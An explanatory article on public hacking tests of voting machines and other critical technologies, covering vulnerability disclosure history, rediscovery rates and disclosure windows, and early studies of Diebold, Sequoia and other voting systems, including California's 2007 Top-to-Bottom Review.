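# Public hacking tests of voting machines, medical devices, cars and AI systems

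## What it means to open a technology to hackers

In public adversarial testing, people outside a maker's control attack a real product, and their findings are made public. The products are those that lives, elections or public safety depend on: voting machines, medical devices, cars and, more recently, AI systems. The testers may be academics, hobbyists, security companies or visitors to a conference. Sometimes the vendor (the company or project that makes the product and can repair it) or a government invites them, and sometimes they buy the product and start without asking anyone. The security trade calls these testers hackers, a word it uses for anyone who works out how to make a system do what its designers did not intend, whether or not they mean harm.

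### Four features and their neighbours

Public hacking tests have four distinguishing features. The testers are outsiders whom the vendor neither employs nor directs. They act as attackers, trying whatever might work instead of following a checklist. They test a version of the product that customers already use or soon will. The public learns the results, though not necessarily in full or immediately. Each feature is a matter of degree, and several better-known kinds of security testing have some of the four but not all.

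Certification testing is fairly open, but it mainly checks a machine against a written standard. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) describes the process for voting systems that seek US federal certification, where the standard is the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. An accredited laboratory submits a test plan to the commission for approval, then writes test cases, which are step-by-step procedures that trained staff can repeat with the same result. The manufacturer pays the laboratory, but the fee must not depend on the outcome. The commission publishes the report, except for information protected by law. This testing can miss a weakness that no requirement covers.

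Partly for that reason, certification has also come to include penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system under controlled conditions. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has required such tests since late 2022, according to its *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), and Congress has since written a requirement into law. But manufacturers and the accredited laboratories manage these tests, so an outsider still cannot pick a machine, attack it and report on it. The *SECURE IT Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, proposed both penetration testing within certification and a separate pilot programme for independent security testing.

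Companies in every industry also hire penetration testers privately, and these testers can use the same methods as in a public test. In a typical definition of penetration testing from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors try to defeat a system's security features while "working under specific constraints". In a private test, the client pays the testers, agrees the constraints with them and normally keeps the report.

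Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes, so the target can include staff and procedures as well as a product. A company's own red team may well be more skilled than outside hackers, and it usually knows the product better. But the company decides what the team attacks and how much of the results to publish.

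### Vulnerability, exploit, incident

Suppose a county counts its paper ballots with a scanner whose maintenance menu is protected by a password that anyone could guess. The password is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use. A tester writes a short script that enters the password and swaps the totals of two candidates. The script is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. If somebody runs it during an election and the county reports a false count, the altered count is an incident.

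Several definitions in NIST's *security incident* entry include events that only potentially endanger a system, so an election office could arguably log a stranger's failed password guess as an incident. People who ask whether somebody hacked an election usually have a narrower sense in mind, harm that has happened. Testers of AI systems also report flaws, a broader category than vulnerabilities. It covers any undesirable behaviour they can show to recur, whether or not it helps an attacker.

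Evidence of a vulnerability does not show that an exploit exists. Most of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry depend on what somebody could do, and in the invented case there might be little to do. The menu might open only when a technician's key is in the machine, or it might control only the brightness of the screen. An exploit, in turn, does not show that an incident has occurred. To change a result, an attacker would have to reach the scanner at the right time, get past the seals on its case, and hope that nobody compares the totals with the paper ballots. A demonstration on a table, with the case open and no poll workers present, skips these steps.

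Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software are never used in a known attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises work by Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities, about 4%. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tracked vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 until October 2026. For 13 large US organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, 4.6% had public exploit code and 2.4% had been used in real attacks. For the thousands of vendors behind most of the catalogue, from large firms such as Samsung and Siemens to developers of website plugins, the shares were 4.8% and 1.5%. Mosk calls public exploit code and real attacks "only loosely linked", because attackers never use much of the code that researchers publish and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

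Other estimates of the share of vulnerabilities used in real attacks range from 0.5% to 5%, mostly because they count different things. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that puts the share at 5%. It also notes that the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities covers only 0.5% of the catalogue, but that list leaves out vulnerabilities that do not matter to government systems or critical infrastructure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a figure of 1.4%, which is the number of vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026 divided by the number published in the same months.

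All of these figures are minimums because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and people watch some products more closely than others. In Mosk's data, the first evidence of attacks on the 13 US organisations' products typically appeared on the day the vulnerability became public. For Chinese vendors' products, mostly routers and cameras, it took a median of 175 days, although the eventual share under attack was no lower than for most other vendors. Probably even fewer people watch for attacks on a ballot scanner that never connects to the internet. The low rates for ordinary software are a reason not to assume that a vulnerability has been exploited, but the guessable password is still unsafe even if no incident is known. The rates are also a poor guide to how often anyone attacks voting machines.

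### Five steps and who controls them

Every test goes through five steps, unless it stalls along the way. They are access, finding, report, repair and publication. These steps condense *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, a US centre that has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988. CERT/CC's version begins with discovery and has separate phases for checking a report and installing a repair. Access is a separate step here because it is often the hardest part of testing a machine that the public cannot readily buy.

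Researchers' access to a product depends on who holds it. Anyone with the money can buy a car and take it apart at home. Voting-machine vendors sell mainly to governments, so researchers depend on a vendor, a willing official or the second-hand market. An AI model usually runs on its vendor's own computers, and the vendor can close a tester's account. Legal risk matters as much as possession, and a vendor can reduce it with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Election bodies commonly include such promises in their disclosure policies. *Election Security Spotlight*, from the Center for Internet Security, explains that these policies also limit the testing and set a timeline for dealing with a report.

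Testers largely decide for themselves how to look for flaws, within the limits of their time, skill and information. At the Election Security Research Forum, a pilot event in 2023, researchers had only a day and a half with voting equipment. The event was organised by IT-ISAC, a body through which technology companies share information on threats. Its *ESRF Event Report* (2024) concedes that these conditions do not match those of an adversary with unlimited resources. Some vendors partly compensated by giving administrative passwords to researchers, who could then play a corrupt insider without first having to break in. When a test finds no flaws, how much that result shows therefore depends on the time and access the testers had.

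After finding a flaw, the tester can tell the vendor, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, the product's owners, or nobody. If the vendor or coordinator receives a report, it checks the report and ranks it against others. At this stage, a vendor can dispute the report or take no action. Governments can restrict whom the tester tells. According to Mosk, Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid researchers to publish details before a fix exists or to share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. The rules also require vendors to inform a ministry within two days.

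The vendor writes the patch, but the hospitals, counties and drivers who own the product have to install it. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. It can be long even in well-staffed offices. Mell and Spring cite a finding that companies deal with about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month, since they need to test each patch against the rest of their software. For election equipment, certification may also delay the patch before it reaches anyone.

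Control over publication is the most contested kind of control. In CERT/CC's table of roles, the finder, the reporter, the vendor and the coordinator may each publish an advisory, so anyone who knows of the vulnerability can publish it unless a contract, a policy or a law forbids it. A tester who follows full disclosure publishes the details at once, while one who follows coordinated disclosure tells the vendor first and publishes after a repair or an agreed deadline. The time between telling the vendor and publishing is the disclosure window, which Mosk puts at 90 days in many cases. CERT/CC notes that the steps need not come in order, and full disclosure puts publication before repair. A longer window gives the vendor more time to repair the vulnerability, but it also gives others more time to find it independently, which is called rediscovery. People have argued over this tradeoff since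 the nineteenth century.

### The formats compared

The table shows how organisers usually divide control over these steps in each format, though individual events vary.

| Format | Who may take part | What access they get | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study | Anyone with the skill and a copy of the product | Whatever they can buy, borrow or reach online; rarely the source code | The researchers, their university or a grant | The researchers, within the law |
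| State-commissioned review | Experts whom the state appoints | Machines and documents, often the source code | The state, or the vendor as a condition of approval | The state, subject to confidentiality terms |
| Public intrusion test | Anyone who accepts the published rules | A working system for a fixed period | The operator | The operator's rules, which may leave testers free to publish |
| Hacker village | Any visitor to the conference | Devices that the organisers have bought or borrowed | Organisers, sponsors and ticket-buyers | Visitors and organisers |
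| Prize contest | Entrants who register or qualify | Named products in named versions | Sponsors, often including vendors | The organiser, usually after vendors have had time for repairs |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or researchers whom the vendor invites | Whatever the vendor lists as in scope | The vendor, for each valid report | The vendor's terms, often with publication after repair |
| Closed forum run by vendors | Researchers who pass a selection | Equipment that the vendors choose | Vendors or sponsors cover the event; researchers may work unpaid | Researchers, under the vendors' disclosure policies |

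In an independent study, the testers control almost everything except their access to the technology and the repair of any flaws they find. Reviewers commissioned by a state have somewhat less control but better access, because a government can require a vendor to open its source code as a condition of doing business. These reviewers are hired, but they still count as outsiders because their client is not the vendor.

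The hacker village, an area at a hacker conference where visitors can examine one kind of technology, is the easiest form of public testing to join. The best-known villages are at DEF CON, a convention held in Las Vegas each summer. OpenSSF (2023), an open-source security group, ranks it among the oldest and largest of its kind. Jeff Moss founded DEF CON in 1993 for about 100 people, and the events site Infosec Conferences puts its attendance today at more than 30,000. Open entry lets many people examine the devices but does not ensure that they are skilled or methodical. Organisers provide the devices they can get, which may not be the ones now in use.

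A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, and it suits products that anyone can reach from home. Because it pays only for findings, it produces reports of individual vulnerabilities but no overall judgement of the product. It meets the definition of public testing only to the extent that its terms allow publication. Some organisations invite reports without offering money. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, allows people to report vulnerabilities in the commission's own online systems, but they give up any claim to payment by doing so.

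Of the seven, the closed forum is the most like private testing, and the 2023 election pilot shows how much depends on its terms. An independent advisory board chose the researchers and excluded anyone who had been in litigation related to election technology companies. Each vendor chose its own equipment, in configurations that no election had yet used. A non-profit paid for travel, and nobody received a bounty. These terms left the vendors a good deal of control, but they gave up more of it over publication. By IT-ISAC's account, the researchers signed no non-disclosure agreements, received a safe harbor and could publish after a repair or a set period. However, some vendors' policies might ask researchers to stay silent even after 120 days if no patch was out. IT-ISAC attributes this partly to certification, which can delay patches for voting equipment and so may also delay public disclosure.

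## 1851 to 2017: the argument over publishing flaws

In 1851 London hosted the Great Exhibition, an international show of manufactured goods in Hyde Park. Alfred Charles Hobbs attended for Day & Newell, an American lock-maker, and told a group of scientific men that every British lock was easy to pick. Chubb & Son, which had patented its "detector" lock in 1818, and Bramah & Co. had the most to lose. Bramah had for decades shown a padlock in its Piccadilly window, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. By the end of August Hobbs had opened both companies' locks, and people were arguing about whether anyone should explain how.

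### Hobbs and the London locks

The fullest contemporary account is by Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). The Chubb lock was on the door of a Westminster vault for valuable papers. Hobbs invited Chubb to watch, but nobody from the firm came. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened the lock in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven, without damaging it.

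The lock had six tumblers, levers that the right key raises to the exact heights that let the bolt slide. Hobbs hung a weight from a tool that pushed the bolt towards its open position, which made at least one tumbler bind. He raised the binding tumbler until it came free, felt for the next one, and went on until nothing held the bolt. Chubb's detector caught any tumbler lifted too high, to alert the owner to the attempt, but Hobbs never triggered it.

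The Bramah padlock took Hobbs longer, 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Three arbitrators had given him 30 days and had the lock fixed between boards so that he could reach only the keyhole. Bramah paid, but protested that the arbitrators had never watched Hobbs work. The firm also complained that only an "experimentalist" could enjoy such conditions, according to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a historian's study of the lock-picking contests. A burglar was indeed unlikely to work under them, but Hobbs had still shown that the lock could be picked.

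George Dodd compiled the 1853 treatise and Hobbs corrected every sheet, so its defence of open discussion comes partly from a man who sold competing locks. The book argues that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. It says honest owners need to know about a bad lock because dishonest people will be the first to use the knowledge, and that discussion also stimulates invention. It compares discussing locks with exposing how London sellers adulterated milk, which taught buyers to be careful without teaching the milkmen anything new.

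*The Times*, by contrast, worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong people, and some journalists deliberately left out Hobbs's methods. Neither side predicted the thieves' behaviour very well. Churchill finds that Hobbs's technique was apparently new to British experts, although someone seems to have tried it on a Bramah lock in 1817, so it is doubtful that many burglars already knew it. But burglars do not seem to have adopted it after publication either. George Price, a safe-maker, made many enquiries and could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock. Only two of the 36 safe-breakings he examined from the mid-1860s involved lock-picking. The gang that robbed a London jeweller in Cornhill in 1865 hammered wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenched the door open.

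Leading makers did respond with improved locks within months or a few years, and Chubb added notches that stopped anyone from keeping steady pressure on the bolt. Patent applications for locks also rose, though a reform of patent law in 1852 would have encouraged applications anyway. Owners of old locks didn't benefit until they bought new ones. Churchill also suggests that the contests kept makers working on locks when they should have been strengthening safes, because the usual rules of the early 1850s excluded force.

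### Kerckhoffs's principle

The next contribution came from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a system of secret telegraphy in a French military journal (Kerckhoffs, *La cryptographie militaire*). *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives them in English. The famous one is the second, which requires that the system not depend on secrecy and that the enemy be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this idea to "the enemy knows the system". Only the key has to stay secret, and Kerckhoffs asked for keys that were easy to change. An army can replace a key quickly, whereas a leaked method means new equipment and training for everyone.

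Kerckhoffs held that designers should assume the enemy knows their method. People often quote this principle in favour of publication, but it concerns how to design a system and doesn't settle whether to publish its flaws. Designers break the rule if their ballot scanner is safe only while nobody understands its maintenance menu, but the person who discovers this still has to decide whether to tell the public before the county can replace the scanner.

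### From private reports to deadlines

At first, the usual practice with computer flaws was to tell the public little. CERT/CC did not disclose vulnerabilities that had no patch (Luening, 2000, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*). Its public advisories covered only the vulnerabilities it judged particularly serious, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. Security specialist Russ Cooper told Government Technology that there was a constant belief that CERT/CC "knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor".

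During the 1990s, researchers who had lost patience with slow vendors turned to full disclosure on public mailing lists. Subscribers to BugTraq, the best known of these lists, publicly analyzed vulnerabilities and exploits. Some researchers gave the vendor a few hours' notice before posting. Vendors complained that they had never had a chance to respond.

A researcher known as rain forest puppy wrote a set of rules in June 2000, partly to answer that complaint. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), he explained that vendors kept appealing to an unwritten standard of advance notice, so he would write one down and follow it himself. His first version allowed two days for contact and five more before publication. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), revised after more than 400 suggestions, gave the vendor five working days to reply but did not require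 a repair in that time. The vendor could expect as long as it reasonably needed if it sent an update at least every five working days, and could expect publication if it stopped responding. The policy relied on goodwill and could not protect researchers from legal action by vendors.

CERT/CC changed its policy that October. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that the centre would publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if attacks had begun, or later if a fix required changing an established technical standard. It would still withhold exploits because, in its experience, they helped few people and harmed many more. In ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), Hernan said the industry was moving away from "polar extremes".

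Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularized a longer deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details, or seven days if the team finds evidence of real attacks. The team waits until day 90 even if the vendor releases a patch sooner, so a patch released on day 47 leaves users 43 days to install it before the details are public.

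These policies are all forms of coordinated disclosure, but they pressure vendors in different ways. RFPolicy mainly requires the vendor to keep talking, while CERT/CC and Project Zero set a publication date that the vendor knows from the start.

### The case for publication and the case against it

The case for publication has three premises, and the lock treatise of 1853 contains a version of each:

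- Attackers know about the vulnerability already or will find it anyway, so silence mostly keeps it from people who would use the knowledge well.
- A vendor that faces exposure repairs its product sooner.
- Users who know about the problem can protect themselves, by installing a patch, switching off a feature or choosing another product.

Opponents have three premises of their own:

- Publication arms people who did not know and might never have found out. Far more people can follow instructions than can work them out.
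- Some products cannot be repaired quickly, however hard anyone presses the vendor.
- A large product has so many vulnerabilities that removing one changes little, because an attacker can use another.

Coordinated disclosure uses arguments from both lists. The deadline presses the vendor to fix the flaw, and the delay keeps the instructions from attackers while the vendor works on a repair. Whether 45 or 90 days is a good compromise depends on how much the vendor needs that pressure and how much the instructions would help attackers, which varies by product.

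The new locks of the 1850s fit the claim that exposure speeds up repairs, as does Project Zero's record of granting only five exceptions to its deadline in 12 years. But that record mainly shows that vendors have reason to believe the deadline. Measuring the deadline's effect would require knowing how long the same vendors would have taken without it. Some need very little time. A person affiliated with OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, told Herr, Schneier and Morris for *Taking Stock* (2017) that open-source projects might patch within seven days, which the maker of a certified voting machine could hardly do.

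The claim that users can protect themselves is the weakest of the three, at least in its simple form. Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often wait months or longer to install a patch. During this patch gap, publication gives attackers information about machines that are still vulnerable. Some users also have no choice of machine, such as voters, who must use their own county's scanner.

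How much publishing a flaw helps attackers depends largely on what the researcher releases. Federal Times reported that specialist developers in a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a fully working exploit. A researcher who describes the vulnerability but withholds the exploit therefore leaves attackers to do that work themselves. This supports CERT/CC's distinction between publishing a description and publishing an exploit, though a good description may still be enough for a skilled attacker.

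Eric Rescorla made the most general case against hunting for vulnerabilities in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), which questioned whether finding and patching them does much good in the long run. The paper cites earlier work on large systems in which testing brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. If a program has thousands of vulnerabilities and each finder happens on one at random, an attacker would probably never have found the one a researcher reports, and fixing it leaves thousands more. The argument depends on there being many vulnerabilities and on two people rarely finding the same one.

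Andy Ozment replied on both points. In a 2005 paper he estimated the stock of vulnerabilities in the BSD operating system and looked for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins. He later studied OpenBSD, a version of BSD whose developers put security first, and found evidence that people were detecting vulnerabilities at a falling rate, as expected if repairs were using up the stock. This evidence is only suggestive, since the rate also falls when fewer people look, and OpenBSD is probably more carefully maintained than most software.

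### Swire's model of when secrecy helps

Computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor, contrasted the two proverbs in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list announcing his paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). In the paper, he asked when each proverb is right.

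His answer depends on the assumptions behind them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes two camps, which Swire called open source and military, and a "semi-mathematical" model in which factors are rated high or low rather than given numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy can last when L is low but wears away when L is high. Swire's example of low L is surveillance, where the eavesdropper gains a great deal by staying hidden. L was high for the Chubb lock, which Hobbs could pick because he learned from every touch which tumbler to lift next.

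The model helps explain why people who work on different products misunderstand each other. Anyone can download a browser and attack it at home thousands of times, so hiding its design does little to protect it. Hiding a guard's patrol route helps more, because an intruder who guesses wrong may not get a second try. A ballot scanner falls in between. Someone who buys one second-hand can practise on it for months, while someone without one has only a few hours on election day.

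Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He objected that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know whether somebody hacked them today. This difference is serious, but the model can probably account for it. If defenders often miss attacks, they learn less from each one than attackers do, and they have more to gain from a researcher who tells them what to look for. But the model has no numbers, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular factor is high or low.

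### How often two people find the same vulnerability

The rate of rediscovery can be roughly measured, and it affects the argument over publishing. If rediscovery is common, attackers will soon find the same flaws as researchers, so each repair removes a flaw they could have used. Rescorla's doubts carry more weight if rediscovery is rare, because a flaw can then stay secret for years.

Two early estimates of how often more than one person finds the same flaw were low, and both were side results in papers about something else. According to Herr and colleagues, Ozment counted the Microsoft bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder and got a rate of just under 8%. They also cite a 2013 study by Finifter and others that put the rate for Google's Chrome browser at 4.6%.

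In 2017 two larger studies appeared within days of each other. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of 207 exploits for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know about. The collection ran from 2002 to 2016, and about 40% of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the privately held vulnerabilities over a year, and less than 1% over 90 days. On average a zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

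These results favour secrecy, but the sample was small and came from a single source. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the study measured how often vulnerabilities became public, while critics of government secrecy worry that a rival agency will find one and also keep it secret. Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, described shorter lifetimes than the study did. He told Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience zero-days lasted about a year on average, and three at most.

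Herr and colleagues instead used vendors' records. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

| Product | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
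| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The table gives corrected figures. The first version of *Taking Stock*, published in July 2017, relied on labels in Chrome's database, where many "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The revised version also dropped a calculation about the US National Security Agency. The original had suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities kept secret by the US government might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

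Even the corrected rates probably understate how often criminals find the same vulnerabilities, which matters most, because criminals do not report their finds to the vendor. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one. Other errors make the rates too high. Bounty hunters may report the same bug under several names, and researchers watch one another's work, so two finds are not always independent.

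The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because their data came from different sources. RAND's exploits came from specialists who kept their findings private. The vendors' records combine reports from outsiders, some of them seeking a bounty, with flaws found by the vendors' own staff and testing software, in products that many people were searching at once. Neither collection seems a good guide to voting machines, medical devices or cars. Fewer people can get hold of those, which should make rediscovery rarer, but the next person to look may well find an easy flaw such as a guessable password.

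### The chance of rediscovery within a disclosure window

A yearly rate does not directly say how risky a 90-day wait is. A simple formula converts it. Let p be the chance that someone else finds the vulnerability within a year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − p. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody finds it within d days is (1 − p)^(d/365), so the chance of rediscovery in the window is

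1 − (1 − p)^(d/365).

At RAND's yearly rate of 5.7%, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4% (1 − 0.943^(90/365)). If the yearly rate were 50%, a figure assumed here for comparison, the chance would be about 16%.

The assumption of a steady daily risk can be checked, because both studies also looked at shorter periods.

| Data | Rate over a year | Formula for 90 days | Observed at about 90 days |
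|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits | 5.7% | 1.4% | under 1% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the formula's estimate is too low by a factor of more than three. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because people stop reporting a vulnerability once a patch is out, so the data undercount later rediscoveries. It may also be that several people quickly find the easy vulnerabilities while nobody finds the hard ones. Either way, a researcher who reports a browser bug and waits 90 days runs a much higher risk of rediscovery than the yearly rate suggests.

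The formula also treats one vulnerability at a time. If the finds are independent, a vendor with ten open reports, each with a 1.4% chance of rediscovery, faces about a 13% chance that someone finds at least one, which may be all an attacker needs.

Confidential flaws can leak without anyone rediscovering them. In March 2003 someone posted three confidential vulnerability reports to the Full Disclosure list, two of which described problems that were not yet public. eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* reported that no patches were available at the time. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people a coordinator has to tell. Rain forest puppy worried that partial warnings make rediscovery much more likely, because researchers who hear that a product has a problem go looking for it.

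The formula also does not distinguish a second researcher, who will probably report the vulnerability, from a criminal, who will use it. It leaves out the damage an attack would do and the number of users who will still lack the patch on the day of publication. A full comparison would weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of publishing. Publishing before a repair makes it almost certain that some attackers will learn of the vulnerability, which is a strong reason to wait when the yearly rediscovery rate is 5.7%.

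The balance shifts as p rises. At the assumed 50%, shortening the window from 90 days to 60 cuts the chance of rediscovery from about 16% to 11%, and a 30-day window cuts it to between 5% and 6%. Project Zero plans to adopt the 60-day window in February 2027 and the 30-day window in January 2028. Shorter windows give vendors less time to write a patch, and if a vendor uses the whole window, users have no time to install the patch before the details are public.

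## 2003 to 2010: researchers take voting machines apart

The researchers who argued over disclosure deadlines in 2000 could download the software they tested, but voting machines were harder to get and vendors kept their programs secret. Between 2003 and 2010, researchers got access through a leak, a private owner, two state governments and an anonymous source. Disputes over their results were partly about how much access they had.

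### How the paperless machines worked

The disputed 2000 presidential election in Florida discredited punch-card ballots. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave states money to replace them, and many counties bought direct-recording electronic machines, usually touchscreens that stored votes in memory without a paper ballot. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) describes how one of these machines worked, the AccuVote-TS made by Diebold, whose voting systems were in use in 37 states.

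Before an election, officials load each machine with a file that lists the contests and candidates. A voter checks in, receives a smartcard and inserts it into the machine, which displays the ballot. The voter touches the names, reviews a summary and confirms. The machine then records the vote and cancels the card, which can't be used again until a poll worker reprograms it. When the polls close, a poll worker ends voting with a special card, and the machine writes its results to a removable memory card for the county's central computer. The machine can also send the results over a phone line or a network.

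The voter can see the summary but not what the machine stores afterwards. *Are Your Votes Really Counted?*, by Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, points out that someone using a cash machine can count the money, but a voter can't take home a receipt showing the vote, because people could then sell their votes. With no paper ballot to recount, the result depends entirely on the software.

Few outsiders could inspect that software. According to *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007), vendors treated it as their property and often cited confidentiality when asked for an independent review. Some also argued that secrecy protected the machines. Local officials could be just as secretive. *Black Box Voting* (Harris, 2004) reports that when Jim March, a Californian, requested records about Alameda County's Diebold system, the county replied that it would not disclose any information about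 it.

Officials relied instead on certification by private laboratories. Vendors paid the laboratories, which generally did not publish their reports. According to Balzarotti and colleagues, the laboratories did no substantial security testing. California commissioned a review of Diebold code that the laboratories had never thoroughly examined (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*). In 2006 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission temporarily barred one laboratory, Ciber, which could not document that it was running all the required tests. Ciber had helped certify more than half of the nationally qualified systems, according to the Ohio Secretary of State's *Project EVEREST* (2007).

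### Diebold's leaked code and the Princeton virus

Kohno and colleagues were able to study Diebold's source code because it had turned up on the internet. They read a version from April 2002, nearly 50,000 lines long, and published their first report in July 2003.

The smartcards were the easiest target. A card did not have to prove cryptographically that it was genuine, so the machine would accept any card that gave the right replies. A voter could buy a programmable card, set it to ignore the machine's command to cancel it, and vote repeatedly. An attacker could learn the right replies without the source code by placing a small device between a real card and the machine to record them. A voter with a homemade copy of the poll workers' card could also end the election on that machine.

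The stored votes were also poorly protected. Every machine that ran the program encrypted its records with the same key, which was written into the code and had not changed since at least December 1998. Kerckhoffs had warned against this mistake. Anyone who learned the key could rewrite the records. The machines also saved votes in the order people cast them, so a poll worker who noted the order of voters could work out how each had voted.

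The code was more than a year old by then, and Diebold might have repaired it, so Maryland and Ohio hired contractors to check. Kohno and colleagues reported that the contractors confirmed the findings and showed that many of the problems remained in machines Maryland had just bought. One team used altered smartcards to vote more than once in a mock election. Ohio's legislature passed a law in May 2004 requiring touchscreens to print a record that the voter could check, while Maryland kept its paperless machines.

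Researchers at Princeton later obtained a real AccuVote-TS from a private party. Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) showed that someone with one minute's access to the machine or its memory card could install software that moved votes between candidates. The software also changed the machine's logs and counters to match, so its own records would show nothing wrong. They found that such software could also spread silently between machines.

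The most important advance on the 2003 study was the finding that a malicious program could spread from one machine to another. A voter with a homemade card could corrupt the machine they were using, but a self-spreading program might reach a whole county from one unguarded machine. Before the November 2006 election, Feldman and colleagues noted that more than 33,000 of these machines were in service, including all those in Maryland and Georgia.

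### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a much larger test, which became the model for a state review. She asked Matt Bishop and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, to recruit the testers, and gave them the equipment, source code and technical documents her office held. State law required vendors to supply information, equipment and money. The vendor ES&S was late with all three for its Los Angeles system, and Bowen withdrew the system's approval.

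The review covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, which 43 of California's 58 counties used. Three teams studied each system:

- A red team attacked the actual machines.
- Six or seven people read the source code. According to the California Secretary of State, one of them was Eric Rescorla, who two years earlier had questioned whether hunting for vulnerabilities was worthwhile.
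- Two or three people read the manuals and the certification reports.

Another team tested whether people with disabilities could use the machines. Dividing the work was useful because a red team can prove that an attack works, and code reviewers can explain why and whether a setting or a seal would prevent it.

All three systems failed. Bishop and Wagner describe a vendor that used its own name as a built-in password and a program that "encrypted" a password by adding three letters to the end. On some systems, a voter could insert malicious software in under a minute while voting.

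Balzarotti and colleagues took complete control of the Sequoia system. They imagined an attacker who slips a doctored USB drive in among those the county office uses. When somebody plugs it in, Windows automatically runs a hidden program that infects the central computer. That computer infects the cartridges that prepare the voting machines, and each cartridge exploits a programming error to replace the machine's software. The new software behaves normally while officials test the machine and starts changing votes on election day. One version prints a correct paper record, waits for the voter to leave, cancels the vote and casts a different one.

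The testers had little time because California law let the state withdraw approval only for elections at least six months away, and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. The review began on 31 May, and the Sequoia red team worked from 12 June to 10 July. *California Study*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the red teams called their results a "lower bound". The team on the Diebold and Hart systems believed it was close to finding several more problems when it had to stop and write its report. The short schedule is therefore no reason to doubt the attacks that worked.

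California published the red-team reports in late July and the source-code reports on 2 August. Bishop and Wagner say they wrote the reports to show how serious the problems were without giving attackers a "road map". CERT/CC made a similar distinction. But the public learned of the problems before vendors had repaired them, which ordinary coordinated disclosure tries to avoid. A primary was six months away, and counties needed the information to change their plans.

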